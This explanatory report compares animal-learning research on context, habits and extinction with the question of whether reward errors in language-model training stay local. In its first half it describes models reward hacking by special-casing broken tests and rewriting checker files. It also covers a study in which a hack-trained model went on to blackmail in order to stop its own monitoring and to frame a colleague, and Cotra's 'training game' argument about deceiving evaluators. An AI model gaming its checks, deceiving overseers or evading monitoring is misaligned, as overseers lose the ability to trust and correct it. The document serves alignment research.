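# Context and conditioned behavior: what animal learning suggests about whether reward errors in AI training stay local

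## What is being compared, and why does it matter whether a reward error stays local?

When an animal learns a behavior through rewards, the place where it learned often affects how much it performs the behavior later. A rat that presses a lever for food in one chamber may press less in a chamber with a different smell and floor, though in other experiments the move makes almost no difference. When an experimenter trains a behavior away, it often comes back once the animal goes somewhere else.

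Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, face a similar problem. They train their models partly by reward. A grader scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Sometimes the grader is wrong. In this report, a reward error occurs when training rewards behavior that its designers did not want, and a quirk is the unwanted habit that results. A quirk is local if it appears only in situations like those where training rewarded it, and broad if it also appears in different ones.

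### A broken test

In one task from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a model has to write a function that reports whether a number is prime. The researchers altered the tests so that one of them passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. A correct function therefore fails, but the model can pass by adding one line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7.

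Zhong and colleagues built such tasks deliberately, to measure cheating. If one ended up in a training run by accident, the program with the extra line would earn the reward and the correct program would earn nothing. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

The model may have learned only to write a special case for an input when a test contradicts the task description. Or it may have learned something much more general, a readiness to work out how any task is scored and exploit the scoring. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the general outcome "portable proxy optimization", meaning a pattern that persists when the task, format or evaluator changes.

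The difference matters because reward errors are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited their training environments before launch and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of the faults were plain breakage, such as problems with empty descriptions, but others were loopholes. One environment leaked the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. If the effects stay local, each missed error teaches the model roughly one bad trick on one kind of task, but if they spread, an error in a coding exercise could change how the model behaves when it manages somebody's email.

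A local error can still be a problem, though, because a quirk that depends on particular cues will not appear in any safety test that lacks those cues, and may then appear when the system is in use.

### Conditioning, from the beginning

Psychologists call this general kind of learning conditioning and distinguish two forms. In Pavlovian conditioning, one event signals another regardless of what the animal does. For example, a tone comes before food, and after enough pairings a dog salivates at the tone. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action. A rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more. Reinforcement is the process by which an outcome makes the action before it more frequent. The broken test resembles the operant case, with the special-casing line corresponding to the lever press.

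Extinction is the decline in responding when the outcome stops, as when the tone sounds without food or the lever no longer delivers any. A developer who repairs the broken test has done something comparable, since the trick no longer earns reward. Renewal, the return of an extinguished behavior outside the context of extinction, is a strong reason to doubt that extinction erases a behavior rather than suppressing it.

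Context is the background in which conditioning takes place, here the chamber with its smell, lighting and floor. Unlike a cue such as the tone, it is present throughout, before and after every reward. In the standard experiment, called a context switch, the experimenter trains the animal in chamber A, tests it in chamber B, and measures how much of the behavior persists.

### What reward does to a language model

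A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together determine how probable each possible answer y is, given a prompt x. Write that probability as π(y | x). In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and the procedure compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's advantage, A. The procedure then shifts the weights θ:

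Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here η is a small step size, and the last term is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more probable after prompt x. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The formula has no term for why an answer scored well.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap between proxy and true reward easy to see. Its models play an arithmetic game in which they combine given numbers to reach a target, but they can also edit the file containing the problem and the file that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking file returns success, while the true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic works. An attempt counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Training uses only the proxy reward, plus a small reward for formatting.

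The formula also gives a fairly exact sense to "local" and "broad". The update was computed from one prompt, but it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other answer y′ to some other prompt x′ changes by

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

The product in brackets is large when the two cases depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they do not. So a reward for special-casing the number 7 will encourage cheating on, say, a spreadsheet task to the extent that the network handles the two cases alike. Only experiments can show how alike it handles them.

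This is also why a system prompt can serve as a context. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that sets the model's role or rules. If it stays fixed during training, it is part of x every time the model receives a reward, much as the chamber is present for every lever press. An experimenter can switch the context by replacing the system prompt while leaving the user's request unchanged.

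Models are sensitive to such text. When Zhong and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions, the cheating rate of GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 92% to 1% on one set of impossible tasks. But the strict wording told the model to stop and report flawed tests, so GPT-5 may just have been following instructions, which the chambers never gave the rats. The parallel between chambers and system prompts is an inference from how training works, and these experiments were not designed to show it.

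### Does reward build habits or a pursuit of reward?

AI risk researchers were arguing over this well before they had much data. Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope stress that a reward's effect depends heavily on the situation in which it arrives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, summarizes their "shard theory", which treats human values as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. (CHAI is an AI safety research center at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoc.) In the theory's account, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the moment, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke.

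Turner applied this to AI with the example of a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing trash and cans at that moment, so the update strengthens its routines for handling them. It has not been thinking about the button, so there is no button-seeking thought to strengthen. The fact that training selects for agents that get reward doesn't show that they will seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward. If the goal was the only red object around, for example, training also selected for approaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want friends and food.

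This reasoning suggests that a model learns a rule about contradictory tests from the broken test, rather than a love of high scores. The rule could still apply broadly, just as a trash-collecting robot might collect trash in many places.

*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) is one of the few pieces to compare this theory with the psychology of learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context does resemble conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern raises a technical objection, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Turner's argument was mainly about the family of methods in the formula above, so he and gwern may partly be discussing different algorithms.

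Turner has since partly revised a different claim, because a language model reads about rewards and graders long before reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner still maintains that the hacks seen so far are unintended solutions to tasks, not attempts to get hold of the reward signal itself. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how far a quirk spreads, because a model could exploit graders everywhere without caring about the number they produce.

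Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) makes the opposing case most clearly. Cotra imagines a future model that plans creatively, understands how its developers train it, and learns from human feedback on a very wide range of tasks. On some of those tasks, the human evaluators will be mistaken or easy to fool, and telling them what they want to hear will score better than telling the truth. The model could be honest and obedient throughout, or it could "play the training game", Cotra's term for looking as good as possible to the evaluators and disregarding what they intended whenever that raises its score. Honesty can score as well as the training game only if no situation in training rewards dishonesty. If even a few do, the best overall strategy is to play the game and watch for those situations.

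The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay explain why variety should make this worse. On a narrow set of tasks, a model can get by on simple rules of thumb. On a very diverse set with many tricky episodes, no set of rules covers every case, and working out how to get reward in each one works better. Cotra argues that penalizing the hacks people catch would teach the model to avoid hacks that people can catch, but would not remove the motive.

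Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, raise a similar worry for a somewhat different reason. They expect models to learn whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward. If supervisors across many tasks reward answers that fit their own false beliefs, then "be convincing" predicts reward better than "be truthful". They also suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. However, their argument requires errors that all reward the same behavior. A wrong prime test, a leaked file name and a flattered evaluator have little in common except that exploiting the grader paid off, and Cotra's argument is needed to explain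 why a model might generalize from that.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes emphasizes the amount of training. Byrnes considers a brain-like AI, which nobody has built yet, and argues that as it keeps learning, its desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including any errors in that function.

The two camps agree that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behavior, but they disagree about what produced it. If a training run contains 100 different reward errors and the model exploits each one ten times, each particular trick earns reward ten times. But if the model found every trick by reasoning about how the grader works, that reasoning earned reward 1,000 times. It also loses little reward on tasks without errors, where it merely leads to the conclusion that an honest solution earns reward. Turner has allowed that on a broad curriculum,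 many tasks may jointly strengthen thinking about reward, while each task-specific routine gains strength only on its own task. This argument depends on the model having found the tricks by thinking about the grader, but a model can also find a trick by chance.

A reward hack can look like a fixed trick and still spread beyond the tasks where it was learned. Khalifa and colleagues recorded one model that nearly always rewrote the checking file, which a few of its earlier training examples had demonstrated, and another that always changed the target number to one it could reach. The hacking still carried over to ordinary coding benchmarks.

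Cotra says she would change her mind if she saw stronger arguments that a model would "generalize habits" rather than "generalize goals". Psychologists have spent decades separating habits from goal-directed actions in rats, so their work is worth looking at. But Cotra puts little faith in evidence from simpler minds. She compares experimenting on the models of 2022 to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans are about to conquer them.

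### Two ways to spread

A reward error could spread in two ways that are easy to confuse. The same behavior could appear in new contexts. For example, the model that special-cased the prime test might also special-case tests under another system prompt or in another kind of programming task. Different bad behaviors, such as lying or sabotage, could also appear.

Jose and Stastny (2026) provide a case of the second kind in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the system prompt hinted at the available hacks. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up doing so nearly all the time. They also tested it in situations unrelated to code. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a human colleague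 for a compliance violation to expand its own role. Misbehavior on these and other tests rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Then they changed the system prompt used in training so that it described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its scores on the misbehavior tests stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. So learning to hack is not enough by itself to produce the harmful behavior elsewhere.

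The effects of a reward error can also spread unevenly across contexts. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model in hackable coding environments. Its hacking rate then rose from 3% to 38% on one new set of coding tasks, but only slightly on two other tests.

The animal experiments mostly address the question about contexts. The experimenter picks one response, such as lever pressing or salivation, and measures how much of it persists when the animal is moved to a different chamber. Researchers rarely check whether training also changes other behaviors, such as whether a rat that has learned to press a lever for food has become more likely to bite its handler.

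## Do animals perform a rewarded behavior only where it was rewarded?

Psychologists had some reason to expect that a change of surroundings would weaken almost anything an animal had learned, because people often seem to remember best in the place where they learned. In an experiment by Godden and Baddeley (1975), divers who memorized words underwater recalled more of them underwater than on land. If memory depends on being in the same surroundings, a rat moved to a new chamber should remember less of its training.

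In Pavlovian conditioning, moving an animal to a different context usually weakens the learned response surprisingly little. Bouton and King (1983) taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with electric shock, then played the tone in a different chamber. They measured fear through conditioned suppression. A rat pressing a lever for food tends to stop when it hears something it fears, so a larger drop in pressing during the tone indicates stronger fear. The rats feared the tone almost as much in the new chamber as in the original one.

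Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont got similar results when a signal predicted food, and with taste aversions, in which a rat avoids a flavor that came before an illness. Other laboratories found the same, and changing the context also had little effect on people who had learned to predict outcomes from cues. Rosas, Todd and Bouton (2013) review many such findings. Nelson and Callejas-Aguilera (2007) concluded that a lack of effect "appears to be the case more often than not".

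There are exceptions, though. In *Context switch effects and Context Experience in Rats' Conditioned Taste Aversion*, rats tasted a flavor once in a distinctive chamber and then received an injection that made them ill. Switching them to the other chamber weakened the aversion if the chambers had been new to them when they tasted the flavor, but made no difference if they already knew the chambers.

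*Context specificity of both acquisition and extinction of a Pavlovian conditioned response* reports learning that was highly specific to its context, which does not fit well with the general pattern. The signal had only ever predicted food, and the researchers had equated the animals' histories in the two chambers. The result therefore conflicts with one common explanation, that animals rely on context mainly when a signal has had more than one meaning. Pavlovian learning tends to carry over between contexts, but nobody has fully explained when it doesn't.

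### Lever pressing carries over less well

A context switch has a larger effect in operant experiments, which are the closer parallel to the broken prime test. Bouton and three colleagues (2011) let rats press a lever for food at any time during a session, then moved them to another chamber, where they pressed substantially less.

One possible reason was that these rats had no signal for when to press. In Pavlovian experiments, a tone precedes the shock or the food, and the animal may learn about the tone and so learn less about the chamber. A rat that can press at any time has only the chamber as a cue. If that explained the difference, giving the rats a signal should have made lever pressing carry over to a different chamber as well as fear does.

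Bouton, Todd and León tested this with 32 rats in *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior* (2014). One set of chambers had black diagonal stripes and smelled of pine cleaner. The other had no stripes, an uneven floor of metal rods and a lemon smell. In one of these settings, called chamber A, a light came on for 30 seconds, 16 times in each of 12 sessions. While the light was on, rats earned food for the first lever press after an unpredictable interval that averaged 30 seconds. Presses with the light off earned nothing.

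Half the rats were then tested in chamber A and half in chamber B. Neither chamber provided food, so the rats could rely only on their earlier training. The researchers counted presses during each light and subtracted the presses in the 30 seconds before it. By this measure, the rats in chamber B responded much less, and the difference was present in the first four trials. The average gap over the three test sessions, inferred from the published statistics, was roughly four presses per light. The two groups pressed nearly equally often just before the light, about twice per 30 seconds in the first session.

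So adding a signal did not stop the action from weakening in chamber B. But this may have been because the rats had visited chamber B only once, had eaten much less there or had never worked for food there. To rule out these explanations, the researchers ran two further experiments in which rats also spent training sessions in chamber B. In chamber A, for example, a rat might learn to press a lever when a light came on. The action and the signal varied between rats. The researchers later tested each rat on its chamber A task in both chambers, without food.

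| What happened in chamber B during training | Did the rats perform the chamber A task less in B? |
|---|---|
| No signal, no lever or chain, no food | Yes |
| A tone, with free food | Yes |
| A tone, with food for pulling a chain | Yes |
| A tone, with food for pressing the lever | No |
| The light, with food for pulling a chain | Yes |

Rats that had earned food in chamber B by pulling a chain were familiar with the chamber, but they still pressed the lever less when the researchers tested them there. Rats that had pressed the lever in both chambers kept pressing when the light came on in chamber B, although they had never seen it there before. When the light was familiar in chamber B but had signaled chain pulling there, lever pressing fell sharply. The change of chamber weakened the action itself, while the light remained effective as a signal. The first of these experiments had only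 eight rats per group, but the second repeated its main result with sixteen.

A fourth experiment addressed two worries. Unpredictable rewards might make a rat pay more attention to its surroundings, so every response earned food. The lever or chain in chamber B might also feel slightly different from the one in chamber A, so for half the rats the researchers moved the original from A to B. By the end of training, the rats were performing a different action in each chamber at almost the same rate, 10.40 times a minute in A and 10.72 in B. But when the action from A became available in B, they were slower to begin and responded less during the first two minutes. Using the original lever or chain made no detectable difference.

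Bouton and colleagues suggest one way to understand this, borrowed from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. People learn that a particular bench will hold their weight, but may not be sure about an unfamiliar bench elsewhere. Similarly, a rat may have to learn that levers in a given chamber are worth pressing.

The size of the effect varies. Nakajima and colleagues (2000) found a smaller effect in one experiment, and two teams that rewarded lever pressing with injections of cocaine, or heroin with cocaine, reported little effect. The drug studies differed from the Vermont experiments in many other ways, so it isn't clear that the drugs were responsible.

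### Does the rat still want the food?

A rat might press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it. This is a goal-directed action, which depends on how much the rat currently values the food. The rat might instead press out of habit, triggered by being in the chamber where it always presses, whatever the food is worth to it. An observer could not tell which it was just by watching the rat press.

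Outcome devaluation separates them by spoiling the food and checking whether the rat still works for it. Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, describes a typical procedure:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter takes the lever away and spoils the pellets for some of the rats. They eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them nauseous, until they refuse the pellets. Control rats receive the same injections and a similar number of pellets, but on different days, so they go on eating them.
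3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The experimenter compares how much the two groups press.

Researchers must withhold the food in the last step, because otherwise a rat could discover during the test that pressing now leads to something disgusting. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, the action was at least partly goal-directed. If the groups press equally, researchers classify the behavior as a habit.

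Adams (1982) found that devaluing the food reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but had no effect after 500. The usual interpretation is that an action begins as goal-directed and becomes a habit with practice.

Practice alone may not be enough to turn a behavior into a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only during a 30-second tone. When the schedule provided food in about half the tones, pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards. When rats could earn food in every tone, pressing became a habit. In experiments without a signal, about 360 rewards can be enough to form a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to a behavior once its reward becomes predictable.

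### Habits and goals in a new chamber

Thrailkill and Bouton (2015) combined the two methods. They trained some rats moderately and others extensively to press a lever, devalued the food for half of each group, and then tested every rat in both the training chamber and a familiar chamber where it had never pressed a lever.

All the rats pressed less in the other chamber. As expected, devaluation reduced pressing only in the moderately trained rats, but it did so by the same amount in both chambers. Suppose, for illustration, that moderately trained rats press 20 times a minute in the training chamber if they still like the pellets and 12 times if they don't. Then 8 presses depend on wanting the food and 12 do not. If the rates in the other chamber are 14 and 6, the gap is still 8, so all 6 lost presses come from the 12 that don't depend on wanting the food.

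Thrailkill and Bouton inferred that even brief training produces some habit, and that a new context weakens the habit but not goal-directed pressing. The extensively trained rats, whose pressing was entirely habitual by this test, also pressed less in the other chamber. The inference assumes that goal-directed and habitual pressing add together.

Steinfeld and Bouton then asked whether a habit can turn back into a goal-directed action. In an experiment reported by Steinfeld, 16 rats had three sessions of lever training in chamber A, enough to produce a goal-directed action, and then 12 sessions in chamber B, enough to produce a habit. After devaluation in both chambers, the rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever significantly less than the controls in chamber A but not in chamber B. Once the rats were back in A, their pressing again seemed to depend on whether they wanted the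 food.

That could have happened because chamber A revived the earlier training, or because the rats had left chamber B. A larger experiment with 48 rats tested this by adding chamber C, which the rats knew but where they had never pressed a lever. Devaluation reduced pressing in C about as much as in A, so leaving chamber B was apparently enough to produce the effect. According to Bouton, when rats learned a habit in one chamber, had the behavior extinguished in a second and were tested in a third, the behavior returned, but again as a goal-directed action.

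Bouton concludes from these results that habits are tied to their context, while goal-directed actions transfer to new contexts. Bouton suggests this might be useful to an animal because habits save effort in familiar conditions, but in a new place the animal needs to find out what its actions can get it. Steinfeld suggests that habits may also be tied to their context because they form after goal-directed actions, and animals often tie the second thing they learn more closely to its context than the first.

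If Bouton is right, Cotra's question about whether a model would generalize habits or goals is partly about whether behavior stays in the contexts where it was trained. A habit of special-casing tests should mostly appear on prompts like those that trained it, while a pursuit of reward should also appear in other contexts. This is an inference from the rat experiments, which don't show which of the two a language model learns.

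### How firm is the claim?

A goal-directed action can transfer to a new place and still become less frequent there. In Thrailkill and Bouton's experiment, moderately trained rats pressed the lever less in the new place, even though the goal-directed part of their behavior seemed to remain intact.

The evidence that a habit turns back into an action is also weaker than the summary suggests. If that claim is right, devaluation should have a larger effect outside the habit's chamber than inside it. Steinfeld tested for that difference directly in both experiments, and it was not statistically significant in either. The conclusion relies instead on a significant effect in one chamber and a nonsignificant one in the other, which is weaker evidence because the two effects may still be similar in size. In the larger experiment, the effect inside the habit's chamber was not far from significance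 (p = .094). In the smaller one, one rat with a very high pressing rate distorted the averages, and the medians showed the expected pattern more clearly.

In another of Steinfeld's experiments, rats trained for 12 sessions in chamber A showed a clear devaluation effect on their first day in chamber B, as if the habit had turned back into a goal-directed action. On the second day there, the effect was gone. Steinfeld calls this difficult to explain and suggests that the habit may have partly recovered overnight. The first-day effect also conflicts with Thrailkill and Bouton's finding that extensively trained rats pressed less in a new chamber but did not become sensitive to the food's value. The experiments consistently show that moving a rat weakens a habit, but their results conflict on whether a goal-directed action then takes over.

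Most of this work comes from one laboratory, although researchers elsewhere have found that context can determine how an animal controls the same action. Gremel and Costa (2013) trained mice to press a lever in two contexts. In one, food depended on the number of presses, which favors goal-directed action. In the other, food depended on elapsed time, which favors habit. After the mice were later allowed to eat their fill of that food, they pressed less in the context that favored goal-directed action but not in the other. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, left mice habitual in both contexts, and damage to a neighboring part left them goal-directed in both. This supports the idea that the two kinds of control coexist, but the mice had learned in both contexts, so the study provides little evidence about how they would act in a new one.

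The devaluation test has problems too, because the evidence for a habit is that devaluing the outcome does not reduce the behavior. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they have not devalued the outcome enough. This is less of a concern for Steinfeld's rats, which refused nearly all the pellets when Steinfeld offered them again after the lever test.

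Garrett and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection. In their theory, an animal sorts its experiences into separate situations, each with its own rules. After long training, it may treat the lever sessions and the sickness as belonging to different situations. It would then keep pressing because it still expects good food in the lever sessions, rather than out of habit. On this account, some behavior that seems to lack a goal is actually goal-directed, but based on the animal's belief about which situation it is in.

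It is also unclear how far the claim applies to people. In one experiment from *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018), participants learned responses to avoid unpleasant outcomes. When an outcome no longer mattered, they reduced the response by 74% on average, compared with 2% for outcomes that still mattered. Extended training did not make them reliably less sensitive to the change. Bouton replies that the participants may have formed habits that something in the procedure then disrupted. An unexpected event can do this in rats. When the Vermont researchers gave rats a surprise meal of a different food just before the test, habitual pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because when researchers find no habit, it could be that none formed or that something disrupted it.

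### How a place could control an action

Bouton and colleagues propose two ways in which a chamber might control lever pressing. In the simpler one, the chamber is linked directly to the response, so being there prompts the rat to press, much as sitting down in a car might prompt a driver to reach for the seat belt. In the other, the chamber is linked to the relation between the response and its outcome. This makes it an occasion setter, a cue that signals when an action will be rewarded but doesn't itself produce the action. The rat learns something like "in this place, pressing the lever gets grain."

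Habits provide the main evidence for a direct link between the chamber and the action. Thrailkill and Bouton's extensively trained rats pressed a lever just as much when they no longer wanted the food, but they pressed less in another chamber. The training chamber's effect therefore can't have depended on the food's current value. Todd (2013) also showed that the chamber does more than remind a rat of food. Rats learned one action in each of two chambers, and each action was weaker in the chamber where the other had earned food, even though both chambers were equally associated with food.

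The evidence for the more complex link comes from Trask and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of operant behavior*. As Steinfeld describes the design, rats learned two actions that earned different foods, and which action earned which food depended on the chamber. In chamber A, for example, the lever produced grain and the chain produced sugar, while in chamber B the foods were swapped. The experimenters then made one food, such as the sugar, aversive in both chambers.

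In the test, the rats favored the lever in chamber A and the chain in chamber B, avoiding whichever action had produced sugar in that chamber. A direct link cannot explain this, because the rats had performed both actions for food in both chambers. A simple association between an action and a food cannot explain it either, because each action had produced both foods. The rats must have learned which action produced which food in which chamber. But they did not entirely stop performing the action that had produced the spoiled food, so a direct link may also have contributed.

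Either structure could account for the experiments with the light. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the chamber first makes lever pressing available and the light then increases it. If so, a familiar light would have little effect in a chamber where pressing had never earned food, but would increase pressing in a chamber where it had earned food under a different signal, which is what they found.

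But pressing before the light did not consistently fall in a new chamber, although it should have if the chamber makes pressing available. The researchers point out that presses with the light off were never rewarded during training, so the rats had learned to hold back in chamber A. Leaving that chamber may have brought back some of this pressing (a case of renewal) and hidden the expected drop.

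## When reward stops, is the behavior erased or only suppressed?

When pressing a lever stops producing food, a rat gradually stops pressing. It may have lost what it learned, or it may have kept that and also learned something new that suppresses the pressing. The experimenter sees the response rate fall in either case. Similarly, if a model stops special-casing inputs after a developer repairs the broken test, the behavior could be gone, or it could still appear under other conditions.

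Psychologists distinguish erasure from suppression by changing something after extinction and checking whether the behavior comes back. If it returns before the animal has received any new reward, extinction did not fully erase it.

### Three tests for renewal

In experiments on renewal, the researchers change the context. Three letters name each design, for the contexts of training, extinction and test.

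| Design | Training | Extinction | Test | What a return of the behavior would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | Extinction did not erase the behavior, though being back in A may have revived it |
| ABC | A | B | C | Leaving the extinction context is enough to bring the behavior back |
| AAB | A | A | B | Leaving is enough even when extinction took place where the animal learned |

ABA renewal is the easiest kind to produce, but its cause is the hardest to identify. Food once came in chamber A, so being there might itself stimulate pressing. The rat might also experience pressing the lever in A as a different action from pressing it in B, in which case extinction in B never affected it. ABC renewal can't result from being back in the training chamber, because the rat never returns there. AAB renewal also rules out the possibility that extinction affected the wrong action, since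 the rat stops pressing in the same chamber where it learned to press. For a language model, the AAB case would be a quirk that training rewards and then corrects under one system prompt, but that returns when a customer writes a new one.

Bouton and Bolles (1979) provided one of the first demonstrations that fear can return after it has disappeared. They paired a tone with shock in one chamber, then played it without shock in a second until the rats stopped showing fear. The fear returned when the rats heard the tone in the original chamber, according to *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues, 2020). *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) also credits the 1979 work with showing that fear can return in a third chamber.

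### Four experiments with lever pressing

By 2011, many laboratories had found ABA renewal of lever pressing, but there was little evidence for the other two forms. *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011) tested all three.

The experiment took place in the pine-scented and lemon-scented chambers that the Vermont laboratory also used in its later work with lights. Thirty-two rats first spent a session in each chamber with the lever withdrawn, learning where free food pellets arrived. They then had five daily half-hour sessions in chamber A, where pressing the lever earned food on the same unpredictable schedule as in the later work, but with no light to signal it. Half the rats then had four half-hour sessions without food in chamber A, and the other half had them in chamber B. On the last day, every rat spent ten minutes with the lever in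 each chamber, about an hour apart and without food. The order of the chambers varied between rats.

The rats in the ABA group pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B, where they had stopped pressing. Those in the AAB group pressed 67.2% more in B than in A. The effect was larger in the ABA group, but all 16 rats in each group pressed more outside the extinction context.

The AAB result is more impressive than its size suggests, because a change of chamber on its own makes rats press less. The AAB rats had learned to press and then to stop pressing in the same chamber, so moving them to a new one weakened the effects of both lessons. Pressing still increased, because the effect of learning to stop weakened more.

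In the second experiment, adding extinction sessions reduced pressing overall but did not detectably reduce renewal. One group of 16 rats had four sessions and another had twelve, all in chamber A. The researchers delayed extinction for the first group so that both groups finished just before the test. In chamber B, 13 of the 16 rats with four sessions and 14 of the 16 with twelve pressed more than they did in A. Across both experiments, 43 of the 48 rats in the AAB design showed renewal.

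The third experiment tested ABC renewal. Sixteen rats learned to press in a new, anise-scented chamber and stopped pressing in one of the two older ones, and 15 of them pressed more in the remaining chamber. The effect was again modest. After learning in A and finding no food in B, the rats could have concluded that levers stop working in unfamiliar places, and so not pressed in C either, a possibility that doesn't arise in AAB.

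The fourth experiment tested one explanation for why ABA renewal is so much stronger. If chamber A stimulates pressing because the rats associate it with food, time in A without food should weaken the effect. For every extinction session in B, one group of rats also spent four 32-minute periods in A with the lever withdrawn. These visits made no detectable difference, and all 32 rats in the experiment pressed more in A than in B. In the earlier AAB groups, which had the lever available, a quarter as many sessions in A had greatly reduced pressing. Pressing in A apparently weakens only when the rats press there without getting food. Bouton and colleagues suggest that A may act as an occasion setter for pressing, though they caution that a richer food schedule might have given the chamber's link with food a larger role.

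### Where renewal fails to appear

Other researchers have often failed to find AAB renewal of operant behavior. Khoo and colleagues list seven operant studies that tested for both AAB and ABA renewal. All seven found ABA renewal, but only two, both from Bouton's laboratory, found AAB renewal. In the other five, the rats had worked for food, heroin, cocaine or a mixture of drugs, and in one of these the "context" was whether the rat was hungry or full. Studies have found ABC renewal more consistently. All six operant studies in the list that tested for it with food or sucrose found it, although one of them found none with alcohol.

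Bouton and colleagues thought they might have succeeded because they compared each rat with itself, which detects small effects more easily than comparing separate groups. Khoo and colleagues point to the free pellets that the Vermont rats received in chamber B before training. If those pellets led the rats to expect food in B, they could have encouraged pressing there later. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the fourth experiment makes it less likely, because time in a chamber without food did little to reduce renewal there.

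Khoo and colleagues then tried all three designs in a Pavlovian task. Rats learned that one sound predicted a small drink, which was 15% alcohol for some and sugar water for others. The researchers counted how often the rats put their heads into the drinking port. After 12 sessions in which the sound came without a drink, they tested each rat in different contexts.

In the ABA design, 19 of 23 rats responded more in the original context. In the ABC design, 15 of 23 responded more in the new context, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = .069). But in the AAB design, only 6 of 23 rats responded more after the move, and 16 responded less. The drop was significant in the rats trained with alcohol, but those trained with sucrose showed no change, and the combined difference was not significant. Khoo and colleagues say the drop may be due to chance. They also suggest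 that the rats had become unfamiliar with context B by the time of the test, so the original learning carried over poorly. If so, the move had the same two opposing effects as in the Vermont chambers, but here the loss from leaving the training context was at least as large as the gain from leaving the extinction context.

The usual ranking, with ABA renewal strongest and AAB weakest, does not always hold either. In *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, Campese, Brannigan and LeDoux (2021) trained 48 rats to cancel an electric shock by crossing to the other side of a box when they heard a sound. Each rat learned this with both a tone and a noise. The researchers then arranged extinction so that each test context was the extinction context for one sound but not for the other. Rats averaged 4.3 crossings when they heard a sound outside its extinction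 context and 3.2 inside it, and the difference was about equally large in all three designs. The two test contexts had matching histories, so the difference could not have come from one context encouraging crossing in general.

People vary widely in how often they return to their first-learned answers after extinction. *Dissimilarities of neural representations of extinction trials are associated with extinction learning* (2024) describes a learning task in which one group of participants did so on about 68% of ABA trials and another on fewer than 1%. The researchers had sorted participants by whether they showed renewal, which made a gap inevitable. But the two groups had made similar numbers of errors during extinction, so performance in extinction did little to predict who would go back to the old answers.

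### Time, a free reward and relearning

An extinguished behavior can also return without a change of place. Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome, extinguished the response, and found that it came back after a break of minutes or hours. This is called spontaneous recovery. According to Bouton, the first response after a delay can be as strong as responses were at the end of training.

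Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished behavior after the animal encounters the original outcome again. If a rat has stopped fearing a tone, a few shocks without the tone can make it fear the tone again the next day. In most of the Vermont experiments, this happened only if the rats received the shocks in the chamber where the researchers later tested the tone. Making the chamber frightening had much less effect on fear of a tone that had never gone through extinction, so the rats weren't simply more afraid of everything.

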